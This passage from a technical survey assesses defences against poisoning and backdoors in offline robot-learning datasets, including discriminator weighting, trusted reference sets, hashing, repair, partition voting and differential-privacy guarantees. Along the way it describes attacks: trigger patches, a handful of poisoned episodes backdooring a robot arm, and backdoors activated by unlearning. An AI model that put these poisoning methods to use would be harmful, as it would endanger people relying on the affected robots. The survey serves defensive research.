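| Only in poison | 0% | 5% | 0 | 0.001 |

The weights make the dataset resemble the reference set. Ordinary clean trajectories count for slightly more than before, which offsets the share of the dataset that poisoned trajectories make up.

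Even a perfect discriminator gives ordinary clean trajectories only 0.556 here, because most of the file is clean too. A real one may instead give them scores near 0. Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, which describes the closest earlier method, that this kind of training pushes the output towards 1 for every reference record and towards 0 for everything else, including good records. In Pandian and Baheri's method, every weight would then fall to 0.001. The defence would have no effect, because training with equal weights is the same as ordinary cloning.

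The discriminator is more likely to memorise the reference trajectories when there are few of them. With 50 reference trajectories and 10,000 suspect ones, balanced batches include each reference trajectory 200 times as often as each suspect one. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) also warns that a severe imbalance between expert and other demonstrations biases the discriminator.

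Xu, Zhan and colleagues correct the discriminator's training loss by subtracting an estimate of the penalty for recognising good records in the unlabelled file. An ideal discriminator would then output the probability that a record is good. But the correction depends on the share of good records in the file, which a buyer facing an unknown attacker doesn't know.

### What the guarantee covers

Pandian and Baheri prove a limit on how far the weighted loss can stray from the loss on clean data:

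error ≤ sampling error + B(1 + C)²δ + B × clipping error

B is the largest possible loss on a trajectory, C is the upper clipping limit, and δ is the discriminator's average error. They describe the guarantee as independent of the contamination fraction α, but this holds only if C is at least 1/(1 − α), the weight a purely clean trajectory should get. Their limit of 2 is high enough only when α is 50% or less.

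For the next table, we assume that clean and poisoned trajectories never look alike. The clipping error is the amount that a clipping limit of 2 adds to the bound, as a fraction of B.

| Contamination | Correct clean weight | Clipping error with C = 2 | (1 + C)² if C is just high enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 0% | 5.1 |
| 40% | 1.67 | 0% | 7.1 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 20% | 12.3 |
| 80% | 5 | 60% | 36 |
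| 100% | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |

Raising C removes the clipping error but magnifies the discriminator's errors. With an average discriminator error of 0.05 and a C of 5, the middle term of the bound is 1.8B, which is more than the largest possible loss, so the bound gives no useful guarantee. At 100% contamination, the bound's assumptions fail because the file contains no clean trajectories to weight.

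Clipping does less harm in practice than in the proof. At 80% contamination, clean trajectories get a weight of 2 instead of 5, but poisoned ones still get 0.001. If the discriminator is accurate, poisoned trajectories make up only about 0.2% of the total weight.

For backdoors, the more serious problem is that the guarantee covers only the loss on clean trajectories, not what the policy does when the trigger appears. The policy may still learn the backdoor from poisoned trajectories with a weight of only 0.001, because no clean trajectories include triggered states. A defender worried about backdoors should therefore delete trajectories with very low weights.

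### The tests

Pandian and Baheri tested the method on D4RL's medium datasets for half-cheetah, hopper, walker2d and ant, a four-legged robot. They corrupted 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the trajectories in one of four ways:

- **Actions:** added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 times the typical action range.
- **States:** added noise with a standard deviation of 5% of each feature's own.
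- **Transitions:** shuffled the next states in the later part of the trajectory.
- **Rewards:** made every positive reward negative.

The reference set was 20% of the expert trajectories, none of which were in the training file. Each result is the average of five training runs, with 50 test episodes per configuration.

The weighted method kept more than 80% of its clean performance at contamination levels up to 60%, for all four kinds of corruption. Ordinary cloning lost roughly 0.8 percentage points of its clean performance for each percentage point of contamination, which left about half at 60%. The weighted method beat the best of three alternatives (ordinary cloning and the offline algorithms BCQ and BRAC) in 93% of the comparisons. Its advantage was largest with corrupted actions, averaging 122%. With lightly corrupted states, it did 3% to 7% worse on the ant and half-cheetah tasks.

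The results at 100% contamination are hard to explain. When every trajectory's actions were corrupted, the weighted half-cheetah policy still scored more than 10,000, compared with about 2,500 for ordinary cloning. Weighting can only favor some trajectories in the dataset over others. If all of them contain the same kind of noise, their weights should be similar, and the two methods should perform about equally. Something other than the weighting probably contributed to the gap.

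Pandian and Baheri also report surprisingly high returns, over 10,000 on half-cheetah and about 6,000 to 6,500 on walker2d. Gong and colleagues trained nine algorithms on the clean medium datasets, and their best policies earned 4,706 and 3,596. Pandian and Baheri may have used different data under the same name. In *medium v0*, Kallinteris describes a half-cheetah dataset in Minari that comes from a separately trained policy and shows fast running without falls.

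Reversing the rewards should not harm cloning, which ignores them, but in the reward test the weighted method kept only 80% to 90% of its performance on half-cheetah and ant. The discriminator may have given low weights to good behaviour because the rewards attached to it were false.

The experiments also omit an obvious comparison, behavior cloning on the reference set alone. If the expert file held 1,000 episodes, a 20% reference set would contain 200 clean expert demonstrations, which might be enough for a buyer to train on without the suspect file.

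None of the corruptions includes a trigger, so the tests show resistance to widespread damage but not to backdoors. The discriminator would have to score single steps or short windows instead of whole trajectories to catch scattered edits.

### When the reference set contains only experts

A discriminator trained to recognise expert data gives low weight to non-expert trajectories, whether or not they are poisoned. Suppose a dataset contains 300 expert trajectories, 600 unpoisoned but mediocre ones and 100 poisoned ones. The ideal weight for the expert trajectories is 1/0.3, or about 3.3, which clipping reduces to 2. The mediocre and poisoned trajectories both get a weight of 0.001. The filter removes nearly all the influence of the poisoned trajectories, but it does the same to two-thirds of the unpoisoned data, some of which a value-based learner could use.

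Researchers working on imperfect demonstrations have noticed the same waste. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) favours actions that improve on the current policy, even if they lie outside the expert data. In *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning*, Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024) judge an action by the state it leads to, so an unusual action counts as good if that state is useful.

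That second rule could lead the method to select a harmful action from a poisoned file. BAFFLE's altered records keep the original next state, so the harmful action would appear to lead to a good state.

A safer approach is to collect the reference set from honest people of varying skill, including their failures. The set also has to be large enough to contain rare behaviour. If 1% of honest trajectories show a recovery from a stumble, a random set of 50 has a 61% chance of containing none. A set of 300 reduces that chance to 5%.

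### How clean the reference set has to be

One poisoned trajectory in a small reference set can greatly increase the weight given to poisoned training data. Suppose 10% of a file is poisoned, and one of the 50 reference trajectories contains the same poison. The ideal weight for poisoned trajectories rises from 0.001 to 0.02/0.10, or 0.2. After weighting, poison makes up 2% of the effective training data, the same share as in the reference set.

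Adding three poisoned episodes to 320 clean ones, about 0.9% of the total, was enough to plant a backdoor in a model controlling a real robot arm. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, trained the model to follow written instructions to pick up a Lego brick and place it on a square. It failed in all 90 trials in which the instruction contained the trigger word, while its success rate without the word stayed at about 50%. With a single poisoned episode, the success rate with the trigger was 6.7%. The trigger word also reduced the success rate of the model trained only on clean data, to 27.8%, so the backdoor did not cause the whole drop.

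Image defences that rely on trusted data can also fail when a few of the trusted images are poisoned. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) contaminated the trusted sets of five defences. One detector normally found 99.95% of poisoned images, but with one poisoned image among its 100 trusted ones, it found 3.11%, far worse than guessing. Another defence normally reduced an attack's success rate to 12.6%, but with eight poisoned images among its 1,000 trusted ones, the attack succeeded 81.8% of the time.

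Careful inspection may not keep poisoned trajectories out of a trusted reference set. Zeng and colleagues found that people were good at spotting wrong labels but did little better than chance when an attacker had slightly altered the image and left the label correct. The equivalent in robot data would be a small change to a camera image or sensor reading that accompanies a plausible action. Recording a new reference set under supervision is therefore safer than picking clean-looking trajectories from the suspect dataset.

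Inspection sometimes turns up poison, and a defender should keep those examples. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, compare each suspect image with a small set that experts have verified as clean or poisoned. Its score is

score = Σ (poisoned examples) exp(τ × similarity) / Σ (all examples) exp(τ × similarity)

where τ controls how much the closest matches dominate. Suppose τ is 10, and a record has a similarity of 0.9 to one poisoned example and 0.6 to each of 10 clean ones. The poisoned example outweighs the clean ones, and the score is 0.67.

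The method found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images and discarded less than 2% of the training data when tested against attacks without a trigger on one standard set of small images. It does not fit a new model to the verified examples, so it can't memorise them. Han and colleagues also found that the spread of clean examples across classes mattered more than their number. This suggests that clean examples of robot data should cover every phase of a task, though they tested only images. The method needs features that place similar poisoned records close together, and a network trained on photographs would not provide such features for joint angles.

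### Hashes and signatures

Records of origin can provide evidence missing from the data itself. The simplest record is a hash, a short string computed from a file. Altering even one byte of the file changes the hash. Gong and colleagues recommend that dataset owners publish hashes so buyers can check that their copy matches the release.

Checking a dataset's hash catches tampering after release, but not poison that the original publisher put in, because a malicious publisher would compute the hash from the poisoned file. Buyers also need to get the hash from somewhere other than the download page, since an attacker who controls that page can replace both the file and the hash. A digital signature helps because only the holder of the private key can produce it.

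Pooled datasets need a separate check for each source. *Sentry* (2025) describes a system that hashes samples as they load for training, keeps a running total of the hashes for each source and compares the totals with the sources' signatures. This works even when the software shuffles the data. However, the comparison comes after the last batch, so a policy trained during the same pass may already have learned from altered records.

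Pandian's follow-up, *dataRLsec* (Pandian and Kshetri, 2026), adds hashing to density-ratio weighting. The algorithm first checks the reference set against a stored hash, then trains the discriminator and policy as before. Protecting the reference set is sensible, since the weights depend on it, but the check does not cover the suspect file. If no stored hash exists, the algorithm creates one from the current reference set, so it would accept a set that someone had already altered.

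The written procedure also appears to contain a mistake, because it stops training when verification succeeds. The paper includes no new test of the defence. Pandian and Kshetri acknowledge that the method needs a reliable and representative reference set and may be less effective against carefully designed attacks.

### Checking how the data was made

A buyer learns more from a record that can be reproduced. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes an audit that replays logged steps in the simulator from the recorded starting conditions and compares the results. Replaying a BAFFLE record would usually expose the substituted action. The check needs a simulator that behaves identically each time, so it can't be used on most real robot data. It would also pass a harmful action that an attacker performed and recorded truthfully.

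Good documentation makes such checks easier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends recording details such as the environment version, behaviour policy, reward definition and any filtering rules. Kallinteris's Minari page lists the author and training algorithm and links to the code that generated the data. A buyer could inspect that code and run it to generate a reference set of trajectories.

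Records of who contributed each trajectory are useful even when nobody can reproduce the data. *OriginBlame* (2026) links each record's hash to its sources and authors, and lets the owner of a dataset mark an author as revoked. A buyer who finds one poisoned episode can find everything else from the same person. But the system identifies authors only by a hash of their name and email address, so an attacker can return under another name.

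Contributor records can also help distinguish clumsy episodes from tampered ones. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) estimates each demonstrator's skill while training the policy. A filter could similarly compare an odd episode with others by the same person. This comparison works best when an attacker mixes poisoned episodes with normal ones, because a contributor whose episodes are all poisoned would look consistent.

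### Shared robot datasets in practice

Shared robot datasets already preserve some information about where their data came from. Hugging Face's *Lerobot Community Datasets v3* combines 791 datasets from 235 contributors, with 50,622 episodes, and stores each contributor's datasets in a separate folder. The largest contributor supplied 57 datasets, or 7.2%, so a user could remove any one contributor's data and keep most of the datasets.

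The maintainers started with 851 datasets and removed some for technical faults such as missing videos or incompatible data types, but they describe no screening for poison. The recording checklist that Hugging Face published in 2025 covers matters such as lighting, camera names and task descriptions, but does not mention hashes or signatures.

Simple screening would catch some attacks. Bühler and Schutera made each poisoned episode by repeating one camera frame for the full 15 seconds and setting every action to the same joint position. A program could easily flag an episode in which neither the image nor the action ever changes, but a more careful attacker would record real movement to avoid this check.

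Buyers can also record their own reference sets quickly. Fifty 15-second episodes take less than 13 minutes, not counting the time to reset the scene. But a set recorded in one room would be a poor match for videos from 235 contributors. The discriminator could tell the two apart perfectly by the table or the lighting, and would then give honest and poisoned episodes the same low weight. A useful reference set for pooled data needs trusted recordings from many rooms, cameras and operators.

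## After flagging: deletion, repair and limits on the harm from missed poison

Once a filter flags records, the buyer can delete them or try to repair them. Deletion leaves gaps in episodes, and neither choice deals with the poison the filter missed. Some training methods therefore limit how much a few bad trajectories can change the policy, without trying to find them.

### What deletion does to the rest of the file

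In tests of ADG, the diffusion-based method, Liu, Yang and colleagues corrupted 30% of the states in D4RL's medium-replay datasets for the three walking robots, then removed exactly the corrupted records. They trained CQL, IQL, the Decision Transformer and corruption-resistant versions of the last two on what was left. Performance did not fully return to its level on clean data, particularly when they started with only a tenth of each dataset.

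Part of the loss comes from how much data deletion removes. Each state belongs to two transitions, so if 30% of states are corrupt, only 49% of transitions (0.7 × 0.7) have two clean states. The reduced hopper dataset has 32,921 transitions, and deleting exactly those with a corrupt state would leave about 16,000.

Sequence models lose even more, because they need unbroken stretches. If 30% of states are corrupted at random, a stretch of 20 steps has a 0.7²⁰, or 0.08%, chance of containing none of them. At a 10% poisoning rate, the chance is 12%. Liu, Yang and colleagues found that the Decision Transformer and its corruption-resistant version failed to function on incomplete trajectories, although both had coped fairly well with corrupted ones. The damage should be smaller when an attacker concentrates the edits in a few episodes, since a defender can delete those and leave the others whole.

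When Liu, Yang and colleagues deleted the steps that ADG's own detector had flagged, IQL did not consistently improve on its results with the corrupted dataset, and a stricter threshold did not help. They then removed the corrupted steps that the detector had missed, but IQL still did worse than with repair. They suggest that dataset size matters so much that losing records can cancel the benefit of cleaner ones.

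### Repairing flagged steps

ADG repairs a flagged step using the steps around it:

1. Train a second diffusion model, the denoiser, on 11-step windows. Leave flagged steps out of its training loss, so that it learns mainly from clean ones.
2. Take the window around each flagged step, treat it as if it were at noise level 30, and remove the predicted noise in stages.
3. Replace only the central step with the result, and leave its neighbours as they were.

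Training the denoiser took about 13 minutes on the walker2d data, and the repairs took another 11.

With random corruption, repair raised the average score by 69.1% for the algorithms that learn from single transitions and by 17.4% for the two sequence models. With corruption chosen to do the most harm, the average gain over all five algorithms was 24.4%. These percentages are large partly because the starting scores were low. For example, IQL's average with randomly corrupted states rose from 24.9 to 37.4, on a scale where an expert scores 100. A few scores fell. With random corruption of states, actions and rewards, the corruption-resistant Decision Transformer's score on the hopper dropped from 58.6 to 51.2.

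Liu, Yang and colleagues also set 30% of the actions to zero, to imitate missing data.

| Task | Score with missing actions | Score after repair | Score with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 3.8 | 31.3 | 38.9 |
| Hopper | 14.0 | 45.5 | 81.8 |
| Walker2d | 7.2 | 32.7 | 59.9 |

Repair recovered 78% of the lost performance on half-cheetah and a little under half on the other two tasks.

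### Whether repair would break a backdoor

Nobody appears to have tested repair on records that contain a trigger. Its effect would depend on which fields the repair changes. If the denoiser restores only the state in a BAFFLE record, it removes the trigger but leaves the harmful action and its false reward paired with an ordinary state. If a tenth of the dataset were altered this way, the trained policy could behave badly all the time instead of only when triggered, although ordinary testing would reveal the problem.

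Restoring the state, action and reward together would remove the link, and the file may contain enough information to do it. For example, the attack by Zhao and colleagues alters the state, action and reward but keeps the original next state, so a denoiser given the steps before and after could infer roughly which action produced the movement. Restoring the action and reward but leaving the trigger in place might be even better, because the record would then show normal behaviour in a triggered state.

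The repair could also fail if the detector misses much of the poison, because the denoiser would then train on it and may learn to associate the trigger with the harmful action. A partial repair may not be enough, since BAFFLE's backdoor still worked when Gong and colleagues added noise to the trigger.

Removing a backdoor after training is another option, but results are mixed. Gong and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean data did little to remove backdoors. Dai and colleagues found that it suppressed TrojanTO's backdoor in Decision Transformers, but the actions were still closer to the attacker's target than they should have been.

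Deleting records can even activate a backdoor. In UBA-ORL, Wang, Li and colleagues describe backdoors that become active after unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen records from a trained policy. For instance, an attacker could supply poisoned records along with others that suppress their effect, then ask for the suppressing records to be deleted. A filter that deleted the suppressing records but missed the poisoned ones might also activate the backdoor.

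### How much poison is left

If a fraction p of the file is poisoned and a filter has recall R and precision P, the poisoning rate after deletion is

residual rate = p(1 − R) / (1 − pR/P)

The table applies this to a file of one million records, 100,000 of them poisoned, with three of the clustering results against BAFFLE.

| Clustering result | Recall | Precision | Poisoned records left | Clean records deleted | Residual rate |
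|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, CQL | 70% | 98.7% | 30,000 | 900 | 3.2% |
| Walker2d, IQL | 100% | 36% | 0 | 178,000 | 0% |
| Hopper, average | 17.3% | 10.4% | 82,700 | 149,000 | 9.9% |

Filtering discards about a fifth of the clean data in the IQL result. In the hopper result, it discards almost as much and leaves the poisoning rate practically unchanged.

A filter needs very high recall to leave very little poison in a dataset. Even if it deletes no clean records, it must catch 91% of the poisoned ones to reduce a 10% poisoning rate to 1%, and 99.1% to reduce it to 0.1%.

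### How little poison is enough

A residual rate of 3.2% may still be enough to plant a backdoor. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) describes an attack on a driving policy trained by cloning. The attacker added a 3 × 3 pixel red patch to some of the frames where the recorded action was to accelerate, and left the actions unchanged. Marking 5% of those frames, or 2.31% of the whole dataset, was enough to make the policy accelerate nearly every time the patch appeared. Normal performance stayed high until the poisoning rate was much higher.

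Every action in that dataset is genuine, so a check for actions or rewards that contradict the recorded movement would find nothing. The trigger is much easier to see than BAFFLE's median velocities, and a cloned policy has no reward estimates that could steer it away from a bad action. A value-based learner with sensor readings could therefore need a higher minimum share of poisoned data. Zhao and colleagues showed that 5% is enough for CQL on Walker2d, but there seems to be no published result for the few per cent that a good filter would leave.

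In Bühler and Schutera's test on a robot arm that follows written instructions, three poisoned episodes out of 323 were enough for the attack to succeed. A defender should not assume that any particular rate of missed poison is safe.

### Training on separate partitions and voting

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) limits the harm from missed poison by using a hash of each trajectory to split the dataset into partitions, for example 50. It trains a separate policy on each partition, and the policies vote on every action. One added trajectory can affect only one partition, and therefore only one vote. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the original and its replacement may belong to different partitions.

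If K policies change their votes from the leading action to the runner-up, the gap between the two shrinks by 2K. The action is therefore safe from K changes whenever

lead of the winning action > 2K

Suppose 40 policies vote to brake and 10 to accelerate. At worst, 14 poisoned trajectories could change the vote to 26 to 24, and the car would still brake. This mathematical guarantee is called a certificate, and it holds for any attack within the stated limit.

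Wu and colleagues tested the method on Freeway and Breakout, two Atari games, and on a simulated motorway called Highway. The results below use 50 partitions and DQN, a standard value-based algorithm.

| Environment | Average number of changes tolerated | Score with ordinary training | Score with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 16.8 | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Highway | 7.2 | 28.9 | 29.1 |
| Breakout | 2.1 | 97.6 | 60.3 |

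Breakout scores varied widely between runs, so the size of the loss there is uncertain. In Freeway, the right action is usually to keep moving forward, and the policies mostly agree. Breakout requires frequent changes of direction, so the votes are closer.

The averages may not reflect the states that matter most, because Wu and colleagues expect votes to be closest at "bottleneck" states, such as when the ball in Breakout is about to reach the paddle. They tried counting votes over several recent steps to widen the winning action's lead. This helped in Freeway, but in Highway a four-step window reduced the DQN score from 29.1 to 13.4 because the car could not change its action quickly enough.

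The guarantee covers only a small fraction of a large dataset. Even a unanimous vote of 50 policies can tolerate at most 25 changes, which is 0.02% of the 121,892 trajectories in the Freeway dataset. More partitions would increase the tolerance but leave less data for each policy. To tolerate poison in 10% of the trajectories, a defender would need partitions of no more than five trajectories each, and most policies trained on so few would perform poorly.

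COPA also needs a limited set of actions to vote on, so it can't directly control the continuous torques of a walking robot. Voting takes time too. An episode of Freeway, with up to 1,000 steps, took 79 seconds with 50 policies and the most elaborate voting rule, compared with 2.5 seconds for one policy.

### Limiting the influence of each trajectory

Liu, Cullen and colleagues use differential privacy, a technique originally developed to stop a trained model from revealing individual records. At each training update, they limit how far any one trajectory can move the network's parameters, then add random noise. They train 50 policies in this way. If two files differ by at most r trajectories, the probability of any training outcome satisfies

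probability with file A ≤ e^ε × probability with file B + δ

Here ε and δ depend on the amount of noise and on r, and smaller values mean that the two files lead to more similar policies. If returns lie between 0 and b, it follows that

expected return with poison ≥ e^(−ε) × (expected return without poison − bδ)

For example, if the policy would earn 80 without poison, ε is 0.5 and δ is negligible, the guaranteed return is 48.5. The published results use a related formula that gives tighter guarantees. Separate versions of the method cover poisoned trajectories and poisoned transitions.

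This guarantee does work with continuous actions. On half-cheetah, a policy trained with moderate noise scored 87.0 without poison, compared with 96.5 for ordinary training. Liu, Cullen and colleagues then poisoned some of the 2,000 trajectories by reversing the signs of the rewards or replacing them with random numbers.

| Poisoned trajectories | Guaranteed return | Return with random rewards | Return with reversed rewards |
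|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (10%) | 48.8 | 79.7 | 68.5 |
| 400 (20%) | 23.2 | 75.9 | 61.0 |

Both attacks did much less harm than the guarantee allows, which is expected because the guarantee has to cover the worst possible attack. Neither attack used a trigger.

Liu, Cullen and colleagues report that their method guarantees at least half the normal return with 7.17% of Freeway trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. These percentages are misleading because the datasets differ in size. Their Freeway file has 976 trajectories, so 7.17% is 70 of them. Since 0.008% of that file would be less than one trajectory, the COPA figure makes sense only for the much larger file that Wu and colleagues used, where it is about 10 trajectories. The advantage in number of trajectories is therefore about sevenfold, not the 900-fold ratio between the percentages. For Breakout, 2.05% for their method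 is about 75 trajectories, and 0.0075% for COPA is about 16.

The noise can substantially lower an agent's score. In Freeway, the DQN score fell from 20.1 to 16.0 at the highest noise level. In Breakout it fell from 385 to 268, and the score of another algorithm, C51, fell from 389 to 103.

### Whether the guarantees cover triggered states

The published return guarantees apply to test episodes without a trigger. A backdoored policy can easily satisfy them because it behaves normally in those episodes. A buyer with a simulator could also measure the return in those episodes, so they would have little need for a guarantee.

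The guarantees for single actions are more useful against backdoors because they hold for any input, including one that contains the trigger. If the winning action leads by more than 2K votes and the dataset contains at most K poisoned trajectories, COPA takes the same action it would have taken without the poison. Liu, Cullen and colleagues prove a similar result for training with differential privacy when the actions are discrete, by comparing the shares of their 50 policies that prefer each action.

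A defender could check the lead at every step after deployment and switch to a safe action whenever it was too small. The defender would not need to know the trigger, but the check works only if the assumed limit on poison is correct. If 10% of the Freeway file were poisoned and the poison were spread evenly, each of the 50 partitions would contain about 240 poisoned trajectories. All 50 policies could then learn the backdoor and vote for the harmful action, and the check would miss the attack because the lead would be large.

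For continuous actions, the return guarantee from differential privacy can in principle cover triggered episodes too, because its proof applies to any quantity calculated from the trained policy, including its return when an attacker shows the trigger. Liu, Cullen and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. The guaranteed return would be a fraction of what a policy trained on clean data earns when the trigger is present. BAFFLE's trigger hardly affects such policies, so the guaranteed return would be nearly the same as in normal use. A buyer can't calculate it without knowing the trigger, and a trigger that disrupts even a clean policy, such as a covered camera, would make the guarantee much weaker.

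There appears to be no published test of either method against a backdoor in an offline dataset.

### Combining a filter with a guarantee

A filter reduces the number of poisoned trajectories that the guarantee has to cover. The table shows how many would remain after filtering if 10% of the trajectories in the files used by Liu, Cullen and colleagues were poisoned.

| Filter's recall | Left in Freeway | Left in Breakout |
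|---|---|---|
| No filter | 98 | 365 |
| 70% | 29 | 109 |
| 95% | 5 | 18 |

In Freeway, the privacy-based guarantee for single actions tolerated an average of 33 poisoned trajectories at the lowest noise level and 102 at the highest. A filter with 70% recall would therefore let the defender use the lowest noise level, at least for an average state. In Breakout, the guarantee tolerated an average of only 17 even at the highest noise level, so a filter with 95% recall would not quite be enough. Both conclusions about recall assume that deleting clean trajectories would not change the tolerance, though it probably would.

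The defender also has to estimate how many poisoned trajectories the filter might have missed. The filter's recall on test poison is only a rough guide, because the real attacker may have used a different trigger.

The combined guarantee also doesn't cover the loss of clean trajectories that the filter deleted by mistake, because it compares the final policy with one trained on the same filtered file without the remaining poison. An attacker could cause such mistakes by adding poison that shifts a cluster or a threshold. A filter avoids this if it judges each trajectory by a fixed rule, such as a known reward formula, because changing one trajectory then can't affect the decision about another. For the same reason, Wu and colleagues assign each trajectory to a partition using only that trajectory's contents.

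### A limit on every method

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that some harm from poisoning is unavoidable in the worst case. They assume that an attacker can replace any fraction ε of the transitions, and that rewards and movements depend linearly on d known features of the state and action. For episodes of H steps, no algorithm can guarantee a shortfall from the best possible return smaller than a constant times

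d × H × ε

The proof assumes that the attacker concentrates the changes where the data is sparsest. Suppose a file covers 100 state-action pairs equally, so each has 1% of the records, and rewards range from 0 to 1. An attacker who alters 0.1% of the file can replace a tenth of the records for one pair and raise its average reward by 0.1. If another action is actually better by 0.05, the altered one now looks better by 0.05. An unaltered file in which that action really was better could look the same, so the learner can't determine from the data which action to choose. Whichever it picks, it loses 0.05 per step in one of the two cases, or 50 points over 1,000 steps.

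Collecting more data does not help, because the amount of poisoned data grows in proportion to the dataset. The limit also holds if the attacker changes only rewards, and even if the learner chose how to collect the data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness is impossible in the worst case when the number of features, d, is at least 1/ε, which is only 10 features at a 10% poisoning rate.

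Filtering can't get around this limit, because the limit applies to any algorithm, including a filter followed by a learner. Filtering can still do far better than the worst case when the poison is recognisable. But a filter that deletes rare clean records can make the worst case worse. If it removes half the clean records of a poorly covered action, an attacker needs only about half as many false records to have the same effect.

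*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that gives less weight to records where its estimates are uncertain. In the linear case, its extra error from corruption matches the lower limit. The algorithm must be given the total amount of corruption, which a buyer normally doesn't know. Zhang and colleagues prove that this kind of knowledge is generally necessary when the data does not cover every state and action well.

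Their limit concerns average return, but the same reasoning explains why backdoors need so little poison. If the trigger never occurs in clean data, the attacker supplies all the direct evidence about what to do in triggered states, and no clean records outweigh it.
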